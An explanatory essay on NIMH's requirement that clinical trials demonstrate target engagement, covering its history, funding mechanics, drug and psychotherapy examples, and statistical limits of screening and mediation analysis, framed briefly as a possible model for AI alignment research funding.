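# NIMH's rule that clinical trials must show target engagement, and whether alignment research should adopt one like it

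## What does NIMH's rule require, and why was it adopted?

The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) is the part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that funds research on mental illness. Since 2014 it has declined to fund clinical trials that test only whether a treatment eases symptoms. Applicants must name a target, meaning whatever the treatment should change in order to help (a receptor, a brain circuit, a habit of thought), and measure whether the treatment changes it. NIMH calls measured evidence of that change target engagement, and it calls trials of this kind the experimental therapeutics approach. Its current page for applicants says that a trial counts as positive only if the treatment improves clinical outcomes and also has "a demonstrable effect on a target".

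AI alignment research, which tries to get AI models to act as their developers intend, has a similar problem. A training method can improve a model's behaviour in tests without anyone knowing what it changed inside the model. Whether alignment funders should copy NIMH depends a lot on what the rule requires in practice and how well it has worked.

### Some vocabulary from clinical trials

Drug trials run in phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn which doses are safe. In Phase II, they look for a first sign of benefit in patients. Phase III trials enroll hundreds or thousands of patients and provide most of the evidence regulators use to approve a drug. NIMH's early drug trials fall around the boundary between Phase I and Phase II. Researchers also distinguish efficacy, which is whether a treatment works under controlled conditions,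 from effectiveness, which is whether it works in ordinary clinics.

A typical drug trial assigns patients at random either to the drug or to a placebo, an inert copy that looks the same. People with depression often improve on placebo, so the evidence for a drug lies in the gap between the two groups. Researchers usually report that gap as an effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores:

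$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Hedges' g is the same quantity with a slight correction for small samples. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the treated group ends up 5 points better than the placebo group, the effect size is 0.5. By the standard calculation, a two-group trial needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and about 175 per group for a smaller effect of 0.3.

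A biomarker is an objective measurement that indicates a biological process. Two kinds of brain scan matter most here. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers inject a radioactive tracer that binds to a particular receptor. A drug that occupies the same receptors blocks the tracer, so the drop in signal shows what share of them the drug has occupied. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, so it detects effects that follow from the drug binding to its receptor. NIMH also encourages applicants to use its Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework for studying functions such as reward or fear across diagnoses rather than one diagnosis at a time.

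### Why NIMH changed its trials

By 2010 drug companies were moving money out of psychiatry. NIMH's *2020 NAMHC Workgroup on Drug Development* (2020), a report by a panel of the institute's National Advisory Mental Health Council, attributes this to slower, more expensive development and to too many candidate drugs failing because they did not work well enough. Doctors widely prescribed the drugs already on the market, but nobody fully understood how they acted, and two large NIMH-funded trials supported the view that they did too little to reduce illness and death. One, CATIE, compared antipsychotic drugs in people with schizophrenia. The other, STAR*D, took people with depression through a sequence of treatments, offering another step to those the last one had not helped. Both were pragmatic trials, which test existing treatments in near-everyday conditions.

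A trial like that can show that a treatment falls short without showing why. Thomas Insel, then NIMH's director, made this his main argument to the institute's advisers in 2013. According to NIMH's summary of his proposal, traditional trials recruit people who share a diagnosis but may have quite different conditions, and then measure whether their symptoms fall. Whatever the result, researchers learn little about how the treatment works or what causes the disorder, so they have little information to help them design the next treatment.

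NIMH's own spending was also part of the complaint. Insel and Gogtay (2015), in *NIMH Clinical Trials*, counted 246 trials with NIMH support in 2014, at a cost of about $145 million, or a tenth of the institute's budget. They wrote that the balance needed to shift from traditional efficacy trials towards testing targets, but did not say how many of the 246 measured a mechanism. The total is also hard to interpret, because NIH had just widened its definition of a clinical trial to include many biomarker studies. Under the old definition, the 2014 figure was about $75 million, down from $125 million in 2009. Roughly half of the $145 million therefore went to studies that NIMH would not previously have called trials, and a fair number of those were presumably already about mechanism.

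Psychological and psychosocial treatments accounted for 54% of the portfolio and medications for 18%. The rule would therefore mostly govern trials of psychotherapy and related treatments, although much of the argument for it came from the failing supply of new drugs. This mismatch is relevant to the objections that researchers later raised.

At about the same time as it brought in the target requirement in 2014, NIMH also introduced recruitment milestones, closer monitoring, and stricter duties to register trials and share data. These changes addressed slow trials and unpublished results rather than mechanism. Members of Congress were complaining that treatment development was slow and expensive, and a study in the *British Medical Journal* had found that fewer than half of NIH-funded trials reached a peer-reviewed journal within 30 months of finishing. Insel and Gogtay reported that NIMH's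 trials took a median of about ten months from the award of the grant to the first participant, and that 84 of the 101 trials that finished in 2014 had overrun their original funding period. Comparing NIMH's trials before and after 2014 therefore shows the combined effect of the target requirement and these other changes.

### From report to rule, 2010 to 2014

*From Discovery to Cure*, a 2010 report by an earlier advisory council workgroup, reviewed what NIMH was doing for drug development while companies and venture capitalists were cutting back. According to a later NIMH call for drug trials, one of the report's recommendations was that the institute invest in early-stage trials of novel agents.

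In 2012, NIMH put "experimental medicine" into practice with the Fast-Fail Trials initiative (FAST). The term was its early name for using treatments to probe how a disorder works. A fast-fail trial is a small early trial designed to let developers drop a drug quickly if it does not produce the predicted biological effect. The FAST investigators, who worked under contract to NIMH, set out to link a drug's dose to its level in the body, and that level to a measured response in the brain. If an achievable dose altered brain function, developers could use that dose in a later, larger trial. If none did, they could stop without running the larger trial. The first round had three trials, which tested AZD7325 in autism, pomaglumetad methionil in psychotic disorders, and aticaprant in mood and anxiety disorders. Aticaprant, which blocks the brain's kappa-opioid receptors, later went into large trials.

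FAST was a drug programme, but in 2013 Insel proposed to the council that all of NIMH's treatment trials follow the same logic. He presented the idea in a "concept clearance", the step at which an NIH institute presents a planned funding programme to its advisers. Researchers would first use the treatment as an experimental manipulation to see whether it changed the hypothesised target, without yet trying to show that patients got better. Once they had shown engagement, they would test whether the size of the change in the target was related to clinical outcomes, and so whether the target had anything to do with the clinical problem. Targets could be molecular, cellular, circuit-level, behavioural or interpersonal, depending on the treatment, which made it possible to apply an idea from drug development to psychotherapy.

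Insel announced the policy at the end of February 2014. *NIMH to Implement New Strategy for Evaluating Psychiatric Research Proposals* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2014) reported his remarks that treatments in future trials would also serve as "probes to generate information about the mechanisms underlying a disorder". He also cited tight funding and urgent clinical needs. NIMH stopped supporting new trials under its previous funding announcements. It issued the first calls for applications under the new policy that year, with money set aside for them, and reissued them in March 2015. By then Insel and Gogtay were claiming that under the new design "a negative finding is just as informative as a positive finding". This strong claim depends heavily on how well the trial measures its target.

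### What an applicant has to do

NIMH's fullest current statement of the requirements is *Development of Psychosocial Therapeutic and Preventive Interventions for Mental Disorders* (2025), a call for early trials of new psychological treatments. Suppose a team applies to test a new training programme that would treat anxiety by weakening attention bias, the tendency to notice threatening things before anything else.

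The team must first name its target and defend it. NIMH defines a target as a factor that the treatment should modify, on the hypothesis that modifying it will improve symptoms, behaviour or functioning, or lower the risk of falling ill. It can be anything from a molecule to a social process. The choice needs empirical support, but an association between the target and a symptom or the risk of a disorder is enough, and so is an evidence-based hypothesis that the target lies on the path to a clinical benefit. Our imaginary team could cite studies in which anxious people show more attention bias than others. NIMH refuses applications that intervene directly on broad social conditions, so the team could not propose to reduce poverty or violence.

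The team then needs a way to measure the target. NIMH wants measures "as direct and objective as is feasible" and encourages applicants to go beyond self-report where they can. It still accepts questionnaires, along with laboratory tasks, physiological recordings, brain imaging and sensors. For attention bias, the obvious choice is a reaction-time task. The team has to show that the measure is valid, reliable and sensitive to change. Sensitivity to change matters because a task that separates anxious from calm people may still be useless for tracking how eight weeks of training affects one person.

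The team next tests engagement, meaning whether the training reduces attention bias by the amount the team predicted. Only after that does it test the relation between target and outcome, by checking whether participants whose bias fell also became less anxious. Researchers call a variable that carries a treatment's effect in this way a mediator, and NIMH's documents often use "target" and "mediator" for the same thing. A team may propose several targets, but it must justify each with its own rationale, hypothesis and measure, and say in advance which ones will determine whether the project continues.

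### How the R61/R33 award enforces the rule

For early trials, NIMH enforces the requirement through funding rather than relying only on peer reviewers' judgement. An R61/R33 award is a two-phase grant. NIMH funds the second phase (R33) only if the first (R61) meets a go/no-go criterion, a result that the applicant and NIMH set in advance. In the psychosocial funding call, the R61 lasts up to two years and the R33 up to three more.

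During the R61, the team develops its measure, settles the treatment protocol and the "dose" (how many sessions, how intense, over how long), and shows that it can recruit people and keep them in the study safely. It must also test for target engagement. Whether this phase needs a control group varies by project, which seems surprisingly lenient given that continued funding depends on the result. The R33 then repeats the engagement test in a larger sample, relates change in the target to change in symptoms, and looks for a preliminary sign of efficacy. Even if all of this succeeds, the team must submit another application to run a confirmatory trial.

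NIMH accepts a higher failure rate for these projects than for ordinary grants in exchange for novelty. It presents the two phases as a way to manage the risk of inconclusive results.

The test at the end of the second year shows only whether the treatment moves the target. The R33 and later trials test whether moving the target helps patients. In the attention-bias example, a team could pass its two-year test by soundly demonstrating that training reduces the bias, then find in the larger sample that anxiety did not change. A loosely supported target can therefore reach the R33 before anyone tests whether moving it helps patients.

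### Drugs, psychological treatments and effectiveness trials

NIMH's requirements are strictest for drugs. Early drug trials must show a pharmacodynamic response, meaning an effect of the drug on the body, that is closely related to the drug's presumed mechanism and rises with the dose or with the amount of drug in the body. The doses that produce this response must be safe and tolerable, and some change in function or sign of efficacy must appear at those doses. If a trial does not show these results, the programme "should not be pursued further". The dose requirement is useful because a drug that changes a brain measure by the same amount at every dose may be acting through something other than its supposed target.

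Most of the drugs in R61/R33 trials by 2020 were existing ones with a possible new use, including oxytocin, ondansetron, L-DOPA, ezogabine, tetrahydrocannabinol and levetiracetam. A separate call, still current, covers new compounds and requires first-in-human and Phase II studies to assess target engagement, which NIH describes in that listing as brain exposure. This is a weaker standard than a dose-dependent response near the mechanism, because a drug can reach the brain without having any relevant effect there.

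Psychological treatments follow the same sequence with less precise measures. PET tracers can't measure attention bias or the quality of a marriage, and therapy has no dose in the pharmacological sense, although NIMH uses the word. Applicants choose the target and measure largely on the basis of their own theory, and peer reviewers have to judge whether that theory is sound.

The next stage is the confirmatory efficacy trial. NIMH's *Confirmatory Efficacy Clinical Trials of Non-Pharmacological and Pharmacological Interventions for Mental Disorders* (2025) requires applicants to already have evidence that the treatment engages its target, some initial evidence that the target matters, and an early signal strong enough to expect an effect size of at least 0.5. The new trial must measure the target again, and NIMH will not review an application that lacks a specified target, a plan to measure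 it, or an analysis linking change in the target to the clinical result. The effect-size condition excludes treatments with modest benefits, however well their developers understand the mechanism. It also requires applicants to predict a moderate effect from small early trials, whose estimates of effect size tend to be unstable.

The rule is least demanding for effectiveness trials, which test treatments in ordinary care. Their primary outcomes are symptoms or functioning, and the main requirement on mechanism is that they examine at least one hypothesised mechanism of action. NIMH asks for pilot data on targets before a full-scale trial, but no funding decision depends on engagement alone. A newer call for trials of whole systems of care, such as changes to how clinics or schools organise their services, also uses R61/R33 awards. Its R61 milestones, however, concern feasibility (partnerships,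 infrastructure, enrolment), and the R33 phase has the much vaguer task of examining how, why, for whom or under what circumstances the change works. An R61/R33 award therefore does not by itself mean that a trial had to show target engagement to get the second phase of funding.

NIMH accepts only mechanistic trials through NIH's "parent" announcements, the general-purpose calls open to proposals on almost any subject. Mechanistic trials study a biological or behavioural process, or how a treatment works, and do not primarily aim to show that the treatment is effective. Investigators planning any other kind of trial therefore cannot use the parent announcements to avoid the calls described above. In its consolidated policy on trials, NIMH (2023) said it would return such applications before peer review. Trials submitted through other institutes' calls in which NIMH takes part must also fit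 the experimental therapeutics approach.

### What the 2020 workgroup said about targets

Joshua Gordon succeeded Insel as director, and in 2020, six years after the announcement, he asked the workgroup on drug development what should count as target engagement for medications and whether NIMH was communicating the priority effectively. The workgroup answered that the institute should clarify what it meant by a "target". It recommended defining the term broadly, as a biological process or molecular event that a treatment modifies and that could thereby produce a therapeutic effect.

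The definition of target engagement covers both molecular events and biological processes, which makes it easy to confuse with proof of mechanism. On a narrow reading, a drug engages its target when it binds to the right receptor. Proof of mechanism is a further step, evidence that acting on the target changes the bodily or mental function that should produce the benefit. NIMH's workgroup wrote "target engagement/proof of mechanism" through most of its report, as though the terms were interchangeable. Under the broad definition, two trials can both report target engagement when one has shown that a drug occupies a receptor and the other that activity in some brain region increased.

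The workgroup described a "gray zone" between a molecular target and a downstream measure, and said that an investigator who relies on the downstream measure has to understand the steps in between. PET generally gives the most confidence about the mechanism, but it works best with drugs that block a certain large family of receptors. Tracers exist for relatively few targets, and drugs that adjust a receptor's sensitivity without occupying its main binding site are often hard to assess with PET. Some highly potent activating drugs work at such low occupancy that a measure of brain activity may be more reliable than a PET scan. For many compounds, therefore, the downstream measure is the only one available.

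The workgroup was firmer in rejecting the inference that a drug must have reached its target because patients improved. It held that a clinical signal cannot reliably support or reject a hypothesis about mechanism. It made a related point about the tail suspension test, in which researchers hang a mouse by its tail and time how long it struggles. A drug that changes this time may be worth following up as an antidepressant, but the result does not show how much of the target the drug has occupied.

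The workgroup conceded that a strict demand for target engagement would have prevented the development of some psychiatric drugs whose targets remain unclear, such as lithium and gabapentin. Lithium has been a mainstay of treatment for bipolar disorder for decades. The workgroup replied that such successes are uncommon and that hoping for more of them is an inefficient way to do research. It may well be right that they are uncommon, but this is an argument about how to spend a limited budget, and it gives no reason to think that a treatment without a known target is less likely to be a good one.

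The workgroup recommended that NIMH accept approaches other than PET and that measures be as close as possible to the molecular event. But it also wanted NIMH to pay to validate pharmacodynamic measures that might predict whether a drug will help patients, with the eventual aim of a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that can stand in for the outcome patients care about. This implies that such measures were not yet reliable enough for that use in 2020. The workgroup also wanted reviewers with expertise in clinical pharmacology, and biomarkers that could identify the patients most likely to respond to a given drug.

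Its view of the fast-fail programme was favourable, with reservations. Members thought the contracts had produced informative results and drawn companies back into early-stage work, but some had found the contracting process complicated and the oversight heavy enough to delay the start of studies. They advised NIMH to define each contract's scope more tightly and to identify available drugs beforehand, including ones companies had shelved. They also questioned the name "fast-fail", which reflects a drug company's wish to save money by moving on quickly, whereas NIMH wanted a rapid and definitive test of a mechanism.

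The workgroup's recommendation on larger drug trials had the clearest result. In 2020 NIMH's call for confirmatory efficacy trials excluded drugs, on the assumption that companies would pay for those trials. The workgroup pointed out that companies have little reason to test old drugs without commercial potential, such as ketamine for depression that has resisted other treatments. It advised NIMH to fund such trials in limited circumstances, with target engagement established beforehand and checked again in at least some of the participants. The current call admits drugs, primarily those without a commercial sponsor, and NIMH refers applicants to the workgroup's report.

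### Does the rule still stand?

As of October 2026, NIMH still states on its clinical trials page that it requires the experimental therapeutics approach for therapeutic, preventive and services interventions. The wording has barely changed since about 2019, when NIMH already defined a positive result as clinical improvement together with an effect on the target.

The calls that put the rule into effect are also still open. NIMH posted the current psychosocial and confirmatory efficacy calls in November 2024 and revised them on March 31, 2025, "to align with agency priorities". The revised texts include the target requirements. Both calls run until October 2027, and NIMH planned to commit $27 million to the confirmatory call and its companions for fiscal year 2026. In May 2026 it issued the *Notice of Change to Key Dates for PAR-25-182* (2026), which updates the receipt dates for the psychosocial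 R61/R33 call and suggests that the programme is still active.

It is harder to say what will happen after these calls expire, because NIH has been changing how it issues funding calls. One change is clerical. From fiscal year 2026, NIH (2025) made the federal website Grants.gov its only official source for funding calls. Another change could matter a great deal. NIH planned to limit the number of highly specific calls in 2026 and rely more on parent announcements and other broad calls. In March, NIH (2026) explained that narrow calls can leave investigators too little room to propose novel or unexpected ideas, and that it wanted to put more weight on projects investigators choose themselves. Later that year, NIH (2026) reported that it was developing broad clinical trial calls organised by type of trial rather than by disease or scientific topic.

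NIMH's rule depends on the kind of specialised call that NIH wants fewer of. NIMH enforces it mostly through the terms of particular announcements: the two-year test, the list of applications it will not review, and the condition of prior engagement. NIMH could try to keep the requirement as a general policy for any trial it funds, much as it already does when it joins other institutes' calls. It could also end up with broad calls that don't mention targets, and leave the matter to reviewers and its own funding decisions. The outcome is not settled, but the current arrangement will have to change if NIH retires the specialised calls, because NIMH does not currently accept applications under the parent announcements for trials whose main purpose is to show that a treatment works.

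## What can a trial that measures mechanism show that an ordinary trial cannot?

When patients on a treatment do no better than patients on placebo, the treatment may have failed to change its target, or it may have changed the target without helping them. Researchers can't tell which happened from an ordinary trial. The scientific case for NIMH's rule is mostly that measuring the target lets them find out.

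### The three links in a treatment hypothesis

A researcher who expects a drug to relieve a psychiatric symptom usually assumes three steps: the drug reaches its receptor in the brain, this changes some brain function, and that change relieves the symptom. Any step can fail, so each needs its own measurement. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2026) describes NIMH's fast-fail trials as a cascade of such steps. PET scans show whether the drug has occupied its receptor. Researchers measure brain function with fMRI or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Clinical scales show whether patients feel or function better.

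An NIMH-funded trial of the drug lanicemine in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) followed this plan. Lanicemine blocks the NMDA receptor, which responds to the brain chemical glutamate, and the researchers expected it to dampen an exaggerated reaction to new stress. *A Proof-of-Mechanism Study to Test Effects of the NMDA Receptor Antagonist Lanicemine* (Lijffijt, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to give 24 people three infusions of either the drug or a placebo. To test the first link, the researchers used EEG measures, including the strength of fast "gamma" rhythms. Lanicemine had strengthened these rhythms in healthy volunteers, and a higher dose had strengthened them more. To test the second, they measured how strongly participants startled at a puff of air while a loud, unpleasant noise might come at any moment. In earlier work, people with PTSD had averaged 6.5 on this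 measure and healthy people 0.6. They tested the third link with a standard PTSD interview, but only as an exploratory outcome. Startle was the primary endpoint, so the trial could succeed even if nobody's PTSD improved.

The first link was the hardest to measure because the team had no direct reading of the receptor and relied on EEG signals that also reflect much other brain activity. The team used one of these, the brain's response to an unexpected sound, both as a sign of engagement and as a measure related to the functional mechanism. This response is an ambiguous sign because ketamine reduces it, while memantine, another NMDA blocker, may increase it. The team thought lanicemine might push a different signal in either direction, so that signal couldn't reveal that the drug had missed its target.

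Functional imaging has a similar weakness. NIMH's 2020 workgroup warned that a drug's effects on the heart and circulation can distort brain biomarkers. Since fMRI infers brain activity from blood oxygen, a drug that alters blood flow could change the scan without changing neural activity.

### How to read the four possible results

If a trial measures both the target and the symptoms, it has four possible results, ignoring partial ones:

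| | Patients improved more than on placebo | Patients did not improve more than on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment engaged its target | Supports the hypothesis and justifies a larger trial, but does not prove that the target produced the benefit | Counts against the target, if the treatment changed it enough, for long enough and in the right patients |
| The treatment did not engage its target | The treatment may work by another route, the measurement may have missed the engagement, or the benefit may be a chance finding | Counts against this treatment or dose, and leaves the target untested |

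Mechanistic trials add the most when a treatment engages its target but patients do not improve. Joshua Gordon, then NIMH's director, gave an example in Psychiatric News' *NIMH Experimental Therapeutics Paradigm Seeks to Revitalize Intervention Research* (2018). Suppose researchers think blocking corticotrophin-releasing factor (CRF), which helps trigger the release of the stress hormone cortisol, will relieve depression. They first show that a drug blunts cortisol release, then give it to depressed patients at several doses. If the patients get no better, Gordon said, "then you have evidence against the target as a mechanism in the disease". Other developers could then stop working on CRF blockers for depression.

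His example is weaker than it looks, though, because a fall in blood cortisol does not show that the drug blocked CRF in the parts of the brain that matter for mood. Two years later, NIMH's workgroup said that researchers must clearly validate any such marker from outside the brain before using it to infer what is happening inside, and described these measures as still exploratory.

Even a good measure of engagement leaves several explanations for a null result. *Gene therapy and RNA-directed medicines in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, lists failed delivery, too little biological change or the wrong kind, unsuitable patients, and a mistaken hypothesis about the target. *Mitochondrial quality control at the ferroptosis-pyroptosis interface in diabetic cardiomyopathy*, which covers heart disease in diabetes, adds timing, since a treatment may correct the right process too late to help.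 Measuring engagement shows whether delivery failed and, if researchers know how much change to expect, whether the change was too small. They still have to rule out unsuitable patients and poor timing before they give up on a target, which will often take more than one trial.

Insel and Gogtay's claim that a negative finding is just as informative as a positive one therefore holds, roughly, only when the treatment clearly engaged its target. If it did not, the trial tested only the drug and the dose, and the researchers learned nothing about whether the target matters. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* recommends the same distinction for stroke drugs. It says developers should not take a drug that misses its target into a large trial, and should reconsider the importance of the mechanism if the drug hits its target but has no effect.

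### Null results that nobody can interpret

An ordinary trial does not distinguish between the table's two rows. Bruce Cuthbert, who directed NIMH's adult translational research, complained in Scientific American's *NIMH Rethinks Psychiatry Experiments* that with many trials "if you get a negative result you have no idea why". According to Insel, more than half of the projects that received NIMH trial funding in 2013 did not have to examine the biology of the disorder.

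The clearest example is tarenflurbil, an Alzheimer's drug meant to reduce production of amyloid-beta 42, a protein fragment that accumulates in patients' brains. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* (Karran and Hardy, 2014) reports that the drug reached half its maximum effect on cells in the laboratory at a concentration of about 250 micromolar. Researchers then gave tarenflurbil or a placebo to 48 healthy older people for three weeks. At the highest dose, the concentration in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord was only about 1.2 micromolar, some 200 times lower, and amyloid-beta 42 in that fluid did not fall at any dose.

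The developers continued anyway. In a Phase II trial of 210 patients, people with mild disease who took the high dose declined more slowly on one measure of daily functioning, but people with moderate disease did better on placebo. More than 1,600 people then took the drug or a placebo for 18 months in Phase III, and the drug showed no benefit. Nobody analysed their spinal fluid for the predicted change in amyloid-beta, so the trial could not show whether that change would help patients. A funder with a rule like NIMH's would presumably have stopped after the study of 48 people.

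Karran and Hardy reviewed six amyloid drugs that had completed Phase III, all of which had missed their primary outcomes, and judged that most of the programmes had not established target engagement. In their view, the worst result of a Phase III trial is one where patients do not benefit and the mechanism remains untested because nobody measured engagement. They acknowledged that they were writing with hindsight, but pointed out that developers knew about some of the gaps at the time.

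Large companies had the same problem across many diseases. According to *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics*, Pfizer reviewed 44 programmes that had reached a Phase II decision between 2005 and 2009. Most failures were due to lack of efficacy, and *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports that in 43% of cases the company could not tell whether it had adequately tested the mechanism. In psychiatry, *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder* attributes the failure of the drug BNC210 in a PTSD trial to too little of it being available in the body.

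Researchers can also miss real engagement. Semagacestat, another Alzheimer's drug, blocks gamma-secretase, an enzyme that releases amyloid-beta. In healthy volunteers it cut amyloid-beta in the blood by up to 73%, but levels in the spinal fluid barely changed. Researchers then infused people with a labelled amino acid for nine hours and sampled their spinal fluid every hour to track how fast the brain was making new amyloid-beta. Karran and Hardy report that production over 12 hours fell by 47% on the lowest dose and 84% on the highest. A go/no-go criterion based only on amyloid-beta levels in the spinal fluid could have ended the programme because the drug wrongly appeared not to work in the brain.

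### What an early screen is worth

The other main argument for measuring targets early is that a small trial can eliminate a drug before anyone pays for a large one. *Torching the Haystack* (2013) presents a model in which such fast-fail strategies shorten the expected time to market, cut costs and raise productivity. Those gains depend on an early test that can predict which drugs will fail.

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate drugs would help patients. That is a plausible order of magnitude, since *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites an estimate that 12.8% of drugs succeed across the clinical phases. A funder can send all 100 to large trials or screen them first with one of two biomarker tests:

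| | No screen | Biomarker tracks benefit | Biomarker unrelated to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working drugs that pass | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Share of other drugs that pass | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Drugs that go to large trials | 100 | 45 | 40 |
| Working drugs among them | 10 (10%) | 9 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| Working drugs lost | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The useful test doubles the success rate of the large trials at the cost of one good drug. The useless one leaves the success rate where it was and throws away six. In general, if a fraction *p* of candidates work, and the test passes a fraction *s* of the working drugs and *f* of the others, the share of working drugs among those that pass is

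$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The test improves on *p* only if *s* is larger than *f*, so only if passing it has something to do with helping patients.

The money a screen saves doesn't show whether it works. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, a 2026 review, puts the median direct cost of a pivotal efficacy trial at about $19 million. At that price, the useful screen in this example saves around $1.05 billion by avoiding 55 trials, and the useless screen saves $1.14 billion by avoiding 60. Cancelling 60 trials at random would save the same amount as the useless screen. To know whether a screen works, a funder would have to find out what happens to the drugs that pass and, ideally, to some of those that fail.

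Testing for target engagement also catches only some kinds of failure. If 10 of 100 drugs work, and all 10 reach their targets, a perfect test would keep those 10 and remove every drug that misses its target. If 60 of the other 90 miss, a quarter of the remaining drugs work. If only 20 miss, and the other 70 engage targets that have nothing to do with the disease, 12.5% of the remaining drugs work. The value of the test therefore depends on why psychiatric drugs fail. Pfizer's review suggests that untested mechanisms were common, but a company that can't tell whether it tested a mechanism also can't tell whether the drug missed its target.

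Criteria for target engagement can be hard to meet. One NIMH project gave the amino acid d-serine to people with schizophrenia to improve their learning during auditory training. *Grant Report on d-Serine Augmentation of Neuroplasticity-Based Auditory Learning in Schizophrenia* gives the project's criterion as an effect size of at least 0.5 against placebo on three measures of learning and brain response. Estimates from small trials vary a lot. A drug whose true effect is exactly 0.5 will fall short on any one measure about half the time, and this one had to pass on all three. A strict threshold keeps weak drugs out of the next phase but also rejects some adequate ones. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* warns that fast-fail trials may also discard interventions whose effects take time to appear, which makes such trials a poor fit for long-term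 studies of child development.

### When the target moves and patients do not benefit

It is tempting to treat a biomarker that responds to a drug as a sign that patients will respond too. The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate endpoint would have to satisfy before a trial could use it in place of the real outcome. The treatment must affect both the marker and the outcome, and the marker must predict the outcome. His last condition is much harder to meet. Once researchers know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help them predict the outcome any better. Writing *Y* for the outcome, *M* for the marker and *Z* for the treatment, this is

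$$P(Y \mid M, Z) = P(Y \mid M)$$

The condition fails whenever the treatment also helps or harms patients by a route that bypasses the marker.

The developers of semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug, had good evidence that it slowed amyloid-beta production, and they planned two Phase III trials with 2,600 patients. They halted both after an interim analysis found more skin cancer and infections among people taking the drug. Patients on the higher dose also lost more of their ability to manage daily life than patients on placebo. The drug's target, gamma-secretase, acts on many proteins besides the one that yields amyloid-beta, including Notch, which helps control how cells develop. Karran and Hardy think the harm probably had nothing to do with amyloid, but expect that nobody will ever find out.

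In the two-by-two table, semagacestat belongs with the treatments that engaged their targets and did not help. But its failure is only weak evidence against the idea that amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease, because the drug had other effects that could have masked a benefit. Karran and Hardy consider the trials highly informative because they gave strong evidence against blocking gamma-secretase with a drug of this kind. How far the drug engaged its target also depends on what counts as the target. It slowed the production of new amyloid-beta, but PET scans in Phase III showed no effect on the deposits already in the brain.

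*First-in-human to proof-of-concept* compares two kidney drugs. Bardoxolone methyl had few mechanistic studies behind it and failed in Phase III, while finerenone had many and succeeded. The semagacestat case also complicates this comparison, because semagacestat's developers did much more mechanistic work than tarenflurbil's, but their drug did worse.

A marker can be a sound test of whether a drug engages its target and still not predict whether patients will improve. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, raises gamma rhythms in the EEG, which is one reason the lanicemine team chose them as a sign of engagement. But Lijffijt and colleagues note that in patients whose depression had resisted other treatments, the rise was unrelated to whether ketamine helped them.

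### Why correlation does not establish mediation

NIMH also expects researchers to test whether the patients whose target changed most also improved most. Even in a randomised trial, this is not a direct test of the third link. Randomisation makes the treatment groups comparable, but researchers don't randomly assign patients to a large or small change in the target, so those who show a large change may differ from the rest in other ways.

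*From Association to Action* (Caminero, 2026) argues that a randomised trial of exercise for multiple sclerosis can establish the effect of offering exercise, but not the effect of being more active, unless researchers know whether participants became more active. Causation can also run backwards. Inactive patients go on to become more disabled, perhaps partly because growing disability had already made them less active. Similarly, people in a depression trial whose mood lifts for some unrelated reason may then respond more strongly to rewards in the scanner.

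Shared causes are a further problem, and a small invented example shows how badly they can mislead. Let *Z* be 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for those on placebo, *M* the change in the target, and *Y* the improvement in symptoms. Let *U* be a patient's general tendency to recover, and *e* random noise in the target, each with a variance of 1 and unrelated to the other. Suppose that

$$M = Z + U + e, \qquad Y = Z + U$$

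The drug moves the target by one point and improves symptoms by one point. But *M* does not appear in the equation for *Y*, so the target has no influence on symptoms. Within each group, the target and the symptoms still have a correlation of about 0.7, because *U* affects both. A standard mediation analysis predicts *Y* from *Z* and *M* together, and here it would give each a coefficient of 0.5. The researchers would wrongly conclude that half of the drug's benefit came through the target.

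The literature on NIMH's own trials often leaves open whether the brain change caused the clinical improvement. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC*, for instance, describes the brain change in the aticaprant trial as "associated with" an improvement in anhedonia (a reduced ability to feel interest or pleasure). The brain change could have caused the improvement, the improvement could have caused the brain change, or the drug could have produced the two separately.

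Better designs can narrow the possible explanations for why a target and symptoms change together. If researchers measure the target before symptoms start to change, it is less likely that the symptoms changed the target, though something else could still have changed both. Randomly assigning patients to several doses shows whether the target and the symptoms respond to dose in the same way, but they might also do so if the drug worked by another route. The most convincing evidence would come from changing the same target by quite different means, such as two drugs with different side effects, and finding that patients improve each time. That takes several trials, so a single R61/R33 award is unlikely to settle whether changing a target helps patients.

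### Would the rule have blocked lithium?

A funder that supports only mechanistic trials may miss drugs like lithium. The 2020 workgroup accepted that loss because it considered such successes uncommon and relying on them an inefficient way to find drugs.

The history of psychiatric drugs makes "uncommon" hard to accept without qualification. Psychiatric News (2012) reported that researchers discovered most medications for mental illness by chance, and quoted Insel's remark that after three decades of broad use "we still don't know how they work when they are effective". If that is right, lithium is fairly typical of the drugs psychiatrists prescribe.

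The workgroup could still be right if it meant that chance discoveries are rare for each compound tried. Accident might have produced most of psychiatry's drugs and still be a poor method, if researchers had to try a huge number of compounds to find them. To judge that, we would have to compare its success rate with that of research that starts from a target, and the workgroup gave no figures for either. As of March 2026, according to Magaraggia and colleagues, no approved treatment had come from a programme explicitly designed around RDoC. This is weak evidence, because RDoC is not the same as target engagement and drugs take a long time to develop, but it doesn't support the claim that starting from a target is more efficient.

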